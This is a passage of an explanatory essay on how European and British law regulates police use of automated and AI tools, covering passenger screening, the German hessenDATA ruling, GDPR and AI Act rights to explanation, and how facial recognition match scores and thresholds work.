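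Forces already write a longer document, a data protection impact assessment, for many tools. Section 64 requires one before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights, and it must describe the processing, the risks and the measures to deal with them. The Act does not require forces to publish it. The assessment of the Metropolitan Police's pilot of Foundry, a data platform from the American company Palantir, did become public, and Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in governance around surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. Outsiders could identify those gaps only because they had the document. But forces write the assessment before the tool is in use, so even a thorough one contains nothing about how the tool later treated a particular person.

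Liberty wants the law to cover individual cases. Its 2026 campaign, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, makes eight demands, including independent testing before and during use, a named human accountable for every AI-assisted decision, and a properly resourced regulator. It also calls for every police AI system to produce a "clear, traceable record of how decisions were reached", and for anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to be told and given enough information to understand and challenge it.

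The word "assisted" would cover both the officer who always follows the score and the officer who checks the face match, so a person's rights would no longer depend on how hard the officer had thought. It would also cover far more decisions. If software transcribes a witness interview and a detective reads the transcript before making an arrest, AI has in some sense assisted the decision, but notifying everyone involved would be a lot of work for little benefit. A threshold based on whether the software's output could have changed the outcome would remove many trivial cases. Liberty's short list also has no exception for covert investigations, though any government that adopted it would surely add one.

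The demand for a record can also be read in two ways. If it means the inputs, model version, output and the officer's actions, any force could comply at moderate cost, whatever model it uses, and would then have the evidence that section 62 does not require. If "how decisions were reached" means the model's reasons, Liberty's slogan, "If you can't audit it, you can't use it", would require police to give up the deep networks behind face matching or persuade a regulator that some other method can supply the reasons.

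## European court rulings on passenger screening and police data analysis

Two European courts have come close to the demand in Liberty's campaign slogan. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for all member states, excluded one kind of software from the screening of air passengers, partly because it might be impossible to work out why it had flagged someone. Eight months later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used similar reasoning about a police system built on software from Palantir, the company behind the London pilot. Both courts limited the methods that police may use, whereas most rules on automated decisions give people something to ask for after the decision.

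### How passenger screening works

An EU directive of 2016 requires airlines to send the booking details of everyone flying into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The details include contact and payment information, luggage and travelling companions. Before the passenger arrives or leaves, the unit's software compares the booking with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", patterns meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. For example, a unit might flag anyone who checks in no luggage and buys a one-way ticket less than a day before departure on a route that drug couriers use. An official then reviews each match without relying on the software, and should pass it to the police only if it supports a reasonable suspicion.

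The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the underlying EU directive was valid. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the CJEU found the screening a serious intrusion because it covers all passengers, whether or not anything suggests a risk. The court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. The national units that screen passengers may compare bookings only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. The screening criteria may concern how someone prepares for and makes a journey, but must not disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, religion or political opinions, even indirectly. They must also take account of facts in the passenger's favour.

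According to a European Commission document that the judges relied on, officials who reviewed the people flagged by the software in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six were false positives. The figure covers both the database checks and the criteria, so it does not show how well the criteria worked alone.

Even good software can produce such a high share of errors. Suppose a million people fly, 100 of them are involved in serious crime, and the software flags 80 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,500 of the others, or about 400 people, five out of six flags are wrong.

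The judges accepted that the errors limited the system's value, but still thought it suitable because it had already identified passengers who posed a risk and because officials could catch the mistakes. They said its suitability "essentially depends" on that human check working properly. Software that made the check impossible would therefore undermine the legal justification for the whole system.

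### Why the CJEU excluded self-learning systems

The CJEU held that the directive's word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review, in particular the criteria and their weights. Suppose a program starts with the one-way ticket rule and adjusts it every night according to which matches the officials upheld. By June it might give most weight to the departure airport and hardly any to the ticket, although nobody at the unit chose this. A passenger flagged in March could not trace his match unless somebody had saved the version used in March.

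The judges also said that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a match. This could make the official's review pointless and deprive the passenger of his right to an effective remedy before a court, under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A passenger who suspected that the program had flagged him because of his ethnic origin would have to persuade a judge, when neither of them could find out what had caused the match.

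The ruling also allows the authorities to withhold the criteria from a passenger while they are handling his case, but they must make sure that he can understand how the criteria and the program work, so that he can decide whether to go to court. If he does, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and the operation of the program. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. The judges who heard Loomis's appeal in Wisconsin never had that much information about COMPAS. These conditions apply to the screening system and are separate from any claim to an explanation that a person may have under other EU law.

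British courts do not have to follow the ruling, which came after the UK left the EU, though they may take it into account.

### The German scale of intrusiveness

The German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. It combined three police databases with phone records, the contents of seized phones and police messages, so officers could search for links between people, places and objects. The state argued that keeping databases separate had hidden warning signs, notably during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. By the hearing in December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and police used the system in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these concerned preventing possible offences, and the rest concerned averting a danger. Hamburg had passed a similar law but never used it.

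The files covered many people who were not suspects, including witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the files was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court started from the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control information about themselves. Police intrude on this right when they collect data. The court held that they may intrude on it again when they analyse the data, because software can produce new knowledge, up to something close to a full profile of a person. The seriousness of the second intrusion depends mainly on the data and the method.

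| | Less intrusive | More intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Suspects and their close contacts | Anyone in police files, including witnesses |
| Adding data | An officer adds files for each search | Software loads whole databases automatically |
| Starting point | A name or a known fact | A search for statistical oddities, with no known fact behind it |
| Result | Dangerous places, or simple matches | A machine's assessment of how dangerous a person is |
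| Method | A few preset matching steps | Many linked steps, or self-learning software |

The more intrusive the analysis, the stronger the police's reasons must be. A serious intrusion requires an "identifiable danger" to something especially important, such as life or liberty. Such a danger exists when specific facts point to a type of incident, in the foreseeable future, involving particular people. For a less serious intrusion, either an identifiable danger or an especially important interest can be enough. If the software only finds faster what officers could have found by hand, the ordinary limits on reusing police data may be sufficient.

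Neither Hesse nor Hamburg had put real limits on the data or the methods, so the judges applied the strictest standard, and the power to analyse data for prevention did not meet it. They declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's continue, under tight conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest. They assessed the laws by what the wording allowed, which included self-learning software, and did not find that hessenDATA itself was self-learning. Hamburg had tried to exclude such software by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the judges saw no significant difference between the two terms.

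The Federal Constitutional Court cited the passenger ruling when it explained the risk of self-learning systems. Such a system can drift away from its human programming until its results are hard to check and the state can no longer supervise it. Police may therefore use these systems only with special procedural safeguards. A law that lets police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly prohibit their use. The court did not decide what the safeguards should be, because the complainants had not properly raised that point.

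Most people never learn that police software has analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and judges get few chances to correct how police use this power. To make up for this, officers must record in each case why they are analysing particular datasets. Where a law leaves the details to the authorities, those authorities must document and publish the criteria they apply. Data protection officers can then check the records and trace an analysis, even if the person concerned never hears of it.

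### A network that has stopped learning

A supplier can train a deep network once and then freeze its weights. Many of the opaque models that police might buy would probably work this way. The CJEU's exclusion fits these models poorly because its wording concerns systems that change, while the court's explanation concerns opacity. Four hypothetical screening programs illustrate this mismatch.

| Program | Changes itself in use? | Can officials follow it? | Excluded by the wording? | Does the opacity argument apply? |
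|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of five travel patterns | No | Yes | No | No |
| Small decision tree that retrains itself nightly | Yes | Yes, if someone saves each version | Yes | Hardly |
| Frozen deep network | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Deep network that retrains itself nightly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A government could argue that a neural network with frozen weights uses "pre-determined" criteria, because the weights are set before it screens any passengers. It could add that the judges objected only to criteria that change without human involvement. The government could easily meet that condition formally if the supplier retrained the network every three months and a manager approved each new version, even if the manager had no idea what had changed.

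Other parts of the judgment weaken this argument. The units must set the criteria themselves and review them regularly, and they cannot review criteria that nobody can state. The criteria must also give weight to facts in the passenger's favour, which a unit would struggle to show from the network's millions of weights. Most importantly, a court must be able to examine how the program applies the criteria, and access to the weights would not make that possible. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, describes the ruling as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. On that reading, the frozen network may fail to comply simply because it learned its criteria from data.

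The CJEU's ruling is probably best read as prohibiting programs that change without supervision, rather than opaque programs as such. An opaque program that never changes would still have to satisfy the rules on review and remedy, and it might do so if its supplier found a reliable way to give reasons. The prohibition rests on one word in a directive about air passengers, so it would not directly cover the van classifier. The argument about effective remedies could apply to other police software wherever EU law governs its use.

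The German judges recognised that even a system with rigidly programmed functions, unable to evolve by itself, can be "largely beyond scrutiny for users and affected persons alike". A law that permits such intrusive methods must provide protection to match. The judges did not ban these systems, but because opacity makes an analysis more intrusive, police need a stronger reason to use it. It is unclear whether the judges would call a deep network self-learning if it stops changing after training. They used "self-learning" as another name for AI, and their description of software detaching itself from its programming could apply to training as well as to later use.

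### Accuracy and human review instead of reasons

Defenders of opaque software can point out that, because officials checked the results, the CJEU accepted a system that was wrong about at least five out of six people it flagged. In the hypothetical case of a million passengers, a deep network that caught the same 80 people but wrongly flagged only one in 12,500 of the others would flag about 80 innocent people instead of 400. The other 320 would avoid close scrutiny of their travel and would probably not mind that nobody could explain the network.

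Police already act on signals that come without reasons. A sniffer dog can't explain why it sat down beside a suitcase, but officers can open the suitcase. An official could treat a network's flag the same way, as a prompt to look at the booking and decide whether the facts justify suspicion. If they do, those facts are the reason for any further action. The CJEU's claim that opacity could make human review redundant seems too strong when an official has the time and information to assess the booking independently.

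An official who reviews a booking usually cannot check her suspicion by opening a suitcase. She judges whether the journey looks suspicious, and nothing may ever prove her wrong. This makes accuracy hard to measure. The Commission's five-in-six figure came from the officials' own reviews, so if they began to trust an impressive new program and upheld more of its matches, the recorded error rate would fall even if the program were no better. Accuracy and human review would then not be independent safeguards, because the measure of accuracy would depend on the reviews.

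Discrimination is even harder to detect in a single review. Every flagged passenger might look mildly suspicious even if the network does not flag equally suspicious passengers from other ethnic groups. An auditor could check for this by comparing how often the network flags each group. But the directive bans the processing of booking data that reveals ethnic origin, so a unit might lack the data for the comparison. If the criteria were a written list, a judge could at least ask why it included a particular departure airport.

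Accuracy and review can substitute for an explanation of a flag when police can quickly check the flag against other evidence, but they are weak substitutes when it leads to months of surveillance or to a database entry that prompts more flags.

### German police laws since the ruling

German legislators responded to the 2023 judgment by writing more powers. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of federal and state legislation to authorise automated data analysis. In October 2025 a committee of the state parliament in Baden-Württemberg recommended passing such a law (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen*, 2025). In Saxony-Anhalt, expert witnesses rejected a similar law before the state parliament was due to vote on it, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* on the digital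 rights news site netzpolitik.org.

The federal parliament, the Bundestag, first debated new digital powers for police and prosecutors in July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises draft laws that would extend data analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, arguing that they leave questions about human control, discrimination and effective legal protection unanswered. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, cannot see why legislators have made so little use of the ways the judges gave them to make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which datasets to include.

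Opacity is also a problem for parliaments. Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that ministers must answer to parliament for what their departments do, and can't do so for software they don't know enough about.

Hesse has moved furthest from the court's caution about AI. After rewriting its law, it lifted restrictions on AI in December 2024, saying it aimed to extend what hessenDATA could do. The law now permits systems that learn from large amounts of unstructured police data, according to *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), a statement to the Federal Constitutional Court from Germany's best-known hackers' association. If the judges find that the law still allows analysis before an identifiable danger exists, their 2023 reasoning would count heavily against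 the AI provision.

The law allows police to use only reliable methods that largely avoid errors and discrimination. As on the court's scale, a more complex analysis needs a weightier reason. The state's data protection commissioner must be consulted before any significant change to the system. Kurz and colleagues doubt that these safeguards work in practice, because Palantir treats the system's internal workings as a trade secret and its staff install updates on police premises. They campaign against such systems and base their case on the law's text and published material, since nobody is publicly known to have examined the source code in Hesse. Bavaria commissioned a review of its own Palantir software in 2023. The review cost €430,000 but did not estimate how often the software produced false matches, and it could not cover later updates.

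According to Bäuerle, two of the new laws faced constitutional complaints by September 2026. The hackers' association gave its statement in the case on the Hessian law. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil liberties organisation, has published a July 2025 complaint against Bavaria's data analysis power, which argues in part that the law is not clear and specific enough. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, notes that such tools usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but that many of the constitutional limits remain unsettled.

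In the Hessian complaint, the judges may have to decide how much of an analysis police must be able to reconstruct. According to Kurz and colleagues, the law requires a log of who opened the system, but not of what the software then did with the data. An update or further training can change how the software weighs and links records, after which nobody can trace an earlier result. Kurz and colleagues want police to record at least which version was running at any given time, and with which settings.

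## The EU right to an explanation

The records that Kurz and colleagues want from the police in Hesse would let an expert repeat an analysis, but someone whose home the police have searched also wants to know why. In the EU, the debate over whether people can demand reasons for automated decisions began with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed companies and most public bodies since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the decision rests on a contract or on the person's consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the result. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, which appears only in Recital 71, a part of the preamble that guides judges but creates no duties.

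Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision. The European Parliament wanted the binding text to include one, but the final version left it out. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and for its "envisaged consequences". But organisations must give the same information in the notices they issue when they collect data, before any decision exists, so Wachter and her colleagues read it as a general description of the system. On their reading, a lender would have to describe how it scores applicants, but not explain why it rejected a particular one.

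Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in the same journal that year. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, can understand and use it. The obvious use is to contest the decision under Article 22. Someone who knows only that a lender considers payment history can't tell whether the lender has confused his payments with someone else's. Metikoš (2024) likewise argues in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* that an explanation should help people contest the result.

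### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A case about a €10-a-month phone contract largely settled the argument. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least adequate reasons why it could not. Another court had to enforce that ruling but did not know what the company should hand over, so it asked the CJEU.

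In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the right to an explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A general account of how the scoring works would not be enough. The explanation must also enable the person to challenge the decision, the point Selbst and Powles had made. Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* calls the judgment an unexpected resolution of the debate that arguably confirmed the right.

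The judges also ruled that an organisation cannot comply just by sending the customer the algorithm, because an algorithm alone is not a concise and intelligible explanation. They suggested that the organisation might instead tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 50 points, adds 10 for each year at the current address, up to three years, and takes off 15 for each late payment. Anyone below 40 fails. A customer with one year at her address and two late payments gets 50 + 10 − 30 = 30. The agency could tell her that with one late payment she would have scored 45 and passed. If one of the late payments was her former flatmate's, she would then know that she lost the contract because of that mistake.

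An organisation can produce this kind of explanation without understanding its own model. Durham, for example, could have rerun HART with one input changed. But the organisation would choose which changes to report, and it could leave out the one that matters to the customer. Decisions based on photographs are harder to explain this way, and Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that after-the-fact explanations of complex models are reliable enough to overturn an unfair decision.

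The ruling also covers trade secrets. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person receives. National law may not set a general rule refusing access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This gives more protection than Loomis had in Wisconsin, where nobody in the courtroom saw the formula, but less than Pickett had in New Jersey, where his own experts could inspect the code. The Austrian customer has to trust that an official or a judge can understand the material and will notice the things she would have noticed.

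### When a score counts as the decision

A company could try to avoid these duties by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

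In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, describe this as a noticeable tightening of Article 22. Many lawyers had thought the article did not apply if a human looked at each case, even if that human habitually deferred to the machine.

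In police work, too, one body may produce a score and another act on it. For example, a regional analysis unit might score suspects while detectives in another town choose whose homes to search. If the detectives search nearly everyone who scores above 80 and hardly anyone below, the score seems to determine who is searched, even though the detectives formally decide. A suspect would need the force's figures to prove this, however, and the SCHUFA ruling interprets the GDPR, which does not apply when police investigate crime.

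### The gap in the police directive

The EU adopted the Law Enforcement Directive, a separate law for police and prosecutors, on the same day in April 2016 as the GDPR. Member states must write the directive's rules into national law, so a suspect normally relies on the national version. Britain did this in Part 3 of its Data Protection Act 2018, while it was still a member.

| | GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive |
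|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Article 22 forbids them unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents | Article 11 forbids them unless EU or national law authorises them with safeguards |
| Which effects count | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | Adverse legal effects, or significant ones |
| Minimum safeguards in the binding text | For contract and consent cases: human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a chance to contest | Human intervention |
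| What a person can ask for | Article 15: the data, its uses, recipients and source, and meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | Article 14: the data, its uses, recipients and source, with no mention of logic |
| Explanation in the preamble | Recital 71 | Recital 38 |

The reasoning in SCHUFA probably also applies to Article 11, because both provisions use the phrase "based solely on automated processing". A judge would need a reason to interpret that phrase more narrowly for a suspect facing a search than for a loan applicant.

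The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is harder to apply to law enforcement. The judges were interpreting the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which does not appear in Article 14 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Legislators probably left it out on purpose, since they were working on the directive and the GDPR together. A plausible motive is that gaming a detection tool is a more serious worry than gaming a credit check for a phone contract.

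A suspect's lawyer would do better to start from Article 11. Recital 38 includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards that should accompany an automated decision, and a person can hardly challenge a decision without one. The passenger screening ruling supports this argument, since the CJEU derived a similar duty from the right to an effective remedy, under a directive that contains no general right to an explanation. The argument seems strong enough to win when software decides alone. However, most police software is advisory, and the argument does not help someone whose case an officer really did decide with the help of such a tool. That person can obtain the data under Article 14 but has no right to an explanation of the tool's logic.

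### What the AI Act makes police record

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates systems according to their risk. Annex III lists the uses it treats as high-risk. For police, they include tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess someone's risk of offending or profile people during an investigation. (The Act bans some forecasts outright. Since February 2025 nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, so a force that wanted a tool like HART would first have to show that it falls outside the ban.)

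Several duties would help someone trace a decision:

- Logs. A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the log must include when each search took place, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result.
- Documentation. The supplier must write down how it designed, trained and tested the system, and keep this for ten years.
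- Instructions. The supplier must give the police enough information to interpret the output, including the system's accuracy and known limits.
- Human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override the result.

Together these come close to the decision record that British law does not require. Metikoš argues that developers cannot simply add an explanation to an opaque model afterwards, and that they must build systems people can contest. The documentation and oversight duties apply while systems are being built. The Law Enforcement Directive also still requires EU police to log their justification for looking up someone's data, a requirement Britain abolished in 2025.

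The Act gives the person affected no right to see the automatic logs or the documentation, which is meant for regulators, so a defendant would have to persuade a court to order disclosure. Police and suppliers have to keep the logs for only six months, unless other law requires longer, and many prosecutions take longer than that to reach trial.

The Act also creates an EU database in which suppliers register high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them. Anyone can search most of it, but entries for law enforcement go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. Those entries include a system's name and purpose but omit the short description of its inputs and operating logic that suppliers must give for other high-risk systems.

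Police forces and other public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Lawmakers kept this duty when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, but a force may now refer to its data protection assessment for anything that both assessments cover. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that reduces the fundamental rights assessment to data protection.

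### The explanation right in Article 86

Unlike the duties to keep records, Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the only individual right in the strict sense in the Act. Parliament added it in 2023, after the Commission's proposal and the position of the member states' governments had both left it out.

The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the current wording. The right belongs to anyone subject to a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a system on the high-risk list, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of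 the main elements of the decision.

The article does not require an automated decision, so it can cover a custody officer who takes a forecast into account. It is less clear how much influence the forecast must have. Recital 171 describes decisions based mainly on the output, which would exclude an officer who treats the forecast as one factor among five. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the right should cover any use of a system that can substantially influence the result, because lawmakers must have meant to add something to Article 22, particularly after SCHUFA had widened it. Their broader reading fits the article better, but a police force would probably rely on the recital.

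Suppliers can also avoid the high-risk classification if a listed system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Kowalski (2026) notes in *AI Act* that suppliers assess this themselves, though they must register the system. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so most tools that score suspects should not qualify. Wendehorst and Dorffner add that a force using a high-risk system cannot avoid its obligations by claiming to have used it only in a minor way. Kowalski also reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can still be high-risk when humans are involved.

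The right to an explanation does not apply where EU or national law makes exceptions or restrictions, so a state could let police withhold explanations during an investigation, much as it can restrict access to personal data. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR may already provide it to someone refused a loan, but the Law Enforcement Directive's right of access does not cover the logic of automated decisions, so Article 86 is potentially most valuable to suspects.

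Article 86 may not entitle a suspect to the reasons for a software rating. It covers the role of the system and the elements of the decision, whereas the GDPR phrase covers the logic of the processing. A police force could write, "The software rated you high risk, and the officer gave this considerable weight alongside your two recent arrests." That is clear and describes the system's role, but it gives no reason for the rating. A suspect could use the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet to argue that an explanation without such a reason is not "meaningful". If courts agreed, Article 86 would be as hard to satisfy with a deep network as a strict reading of Liberty's demand for the model's reasons.

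### Whether Article 86 already applies

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several states had still not appointed their authorities.

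The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including police uses. Those sections contain the rules on which systems are high-risk, and the duties to keep logs and documentation and to provide human oversight. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the right to an explanation in Article 86, and the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. Going by the text, the right has therefore applied since August 2026, sixteen months before most of the duties that would give a police force the information it needs to explain a decision.

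Finding a police decision that the right covers is much harder. Article 6, in Section 1, makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, so a police force could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A suspect could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. That answer is reasonable, but it leads to a more serious problem.

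As Mayer Brown (2026) explains, the amended Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system, such as police forces. Every police tool in use in late 2026 came into service before the postponed date of December 2027, so the exemption, read literally, releases every force from Article 86 for now, even if the article itself is in force. A suspect might argue that the exemption was meant for the technical requirements on products, not for a right that belongs to people. That argument is difficult because the exemption covers "this Regulation" as a whole, apart from the banned practices.

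Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A force that starts using a scoring tool on 1 December 2027 could therefore owe no explanations for 32 months, while one that starts two days later must provide them immediately. Forces and suppliers will have reason to install tools early and to describe later updates as minor. EDRi criticises the postponement for delaying important safeguards, and the exemption for existing systems could delay them by almost three more years for police tools.

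Separate changes to the GDPR could also affect rights in this area. Kowalski reports that in August 2026 Parliament was still considering a second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the EU's data and privacy rules.

### One suspect and each law in turn

In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old courier in an EU country sells his furniture online in October 2026 before moving house, and five strangers pay him within a week. His bank's software blocks his account without any employee looking at it. The bank reports him to the police, whose software combines the report with phone records and scores him 87 out of 100 for links to a fraud ring. A detective reads the report and the score, gets a warrant and takes his phone and laptop.

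He begins with the GDPR, which applies to the bank. The block was an automated decision with serious effects, so the bank should tell him which data it used and how. It might say that the software counted payments from new senders, and that the account would have stayed open with three such payments instead of five. He can send the bank his furniture adverts and ask for a human review. The bank may have to withhold some of this information for a while, because money-laundering rules forbid banks from telling customers that the bank has reported them. Article 86 of the AI Act would probably add nothing, because the Act excludes fraud detection from the credit scoring it treats as high-risk.

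The police don't have to answer him under the GDPR, so he uses the national law that implements Article 14 of the directive. If the investigation is over, he should get a copy of his data, including the score, and any available information about where the data came from. He notices that two of the calls linking him to the ring date from before he had that phone number, and he can demand a correction. He does not learn whether those calls raised his score from 40 to 87. If the investigation is still running, the police may refuse him, and he can ask the data protection authority to check the file on his behalf. The authority may tell him little more than that it has checked.

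Next he tries Article 11. He would have to show that the software had, in effect, decided to search his home. He would probably fail, because the detective had also read the bank's report and a judge had approved the warrant. His best evidence would be figures showing that the police sought a warrant for almost everyone with a score above 80. If he succeeded, he could get a human review and argue from Recital 38 that he is also entitled to an explanation.

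The AI Act helps him least in 2026. He can't open the police section of the database, the logging duty has not started, and the exemption for existing systems probably defeats a claim under Article 86. If the same search took place in 2031, the software should have kept a log that a court could order the police to produce. Article 86 should also apply to the police's system by then, subject to any national exception for investigations. The police would have to disclose that software had scored him and explain how the detective used the score and what else influenced the decision. On a narrow reading of the article, they would not have to explain why the score was 87.

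## Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software scores how alike two faces are, and British police use it in two main ways. Live facial recognition scans people walking past a camera and compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Retrospective facial recognition starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's CCTV, and searches stored photographs for similar faces. Both rely on deep networks, and police may be able to tell someone who was wrongly matched what the score was but not why the software gave it. That person can still ask someone to look at the two pictures.

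### From a photograph to a score

The software finds the face in a picture and aligns the image so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A deep network then turns the pixels into a list of numbers, often several hundred. The supplier trains the network on several photographs of each of many thousands of people. Whenever two pictures of one person produce very different lists, or pictures of two people produce similar ones, the training program adjusts the network's weights slightly. The finished network usually produces similar lists for photographs of the same face, even when they were taken in different light or some years apart.

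Suppose each list had only three numbers:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Watchlist photograph A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Watchlist photograph B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A common way to compare two lists is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. The passer-by scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 against photograph A, and 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48 against photograph B. If the police have set a threshold of 0.64, the software raises an alert for A but not for B.

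Anyone can check this arithmetic and see that the two numbers each contributed half of the 0.96. But nobody chose what the first number should measure. It reflects a combination of pixels that emerged in training because it helped to tell people apart, not a facial measurement such as the width of the jaw or the distance between the eyes.

The threshold also can't be interpreted without the name of the software. Scores from different suppliers are not directly comparable, according to *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's official measurement institute. Essex Police once said they would set their threshold at 0.6 or above. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of software made by NEC, a Japanese company, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.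 Essex was using software from Corsight.

### What police can record

In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the software saved data each time a person appeared on camera: the approximate start and end times, the name of the video, the watchlist, both face images, the identity attached to the watchlist image and the score. To make this a record of the decision, a force would need to add the software version, the threshold and what the officer did.

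| What a wrongly matched man might ask | Can a good record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which picture of me did you use? | Yes |
| Whose picture did it match? | Yes, though the police may have reasons not to tell him |
| What was the score, and what was the threshold? | Yes |
| Would another photograph of me have matched? | Yes, if the force kept that version and runs it again |
| Why did the officer stop me? | Yes, if she wrote down her reasons |
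| Why did the software score our faces as alike? | No |

Answering the last question would take a separate explanation technique.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) describes how a live system deletes a passer-by's data after a few seconds if their match score is below the threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, an officer receives the image on a handheld device and decides whether to act. Deleting the data protects the privacy of thousands of people, but it also makes the system harder to audit.

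### How likely an alert is to be right

The 2026 test used video from five live deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The 401 volunteers, a mix of actors, extras and police cadets, had each walked past the cameras about ten times among the crowd. With a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000 images, the National Physical Laboratory expects the software to catch 89% of the people on the list who walk past, and to wrongly flag one in 5,700 of the people who are not on it.

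Suppose 28,500 people walk past and ten of them are on the watchlist. The table uses the laboratory's rates for four thresholds.

| Threshold | Expected true alerts | Expected false alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 9.4 | 34 | 21% |
| 50 | 9.2 | 15 | 38% |
| 55 | 8.9 | 5 | 64% |
| 60 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 86% |

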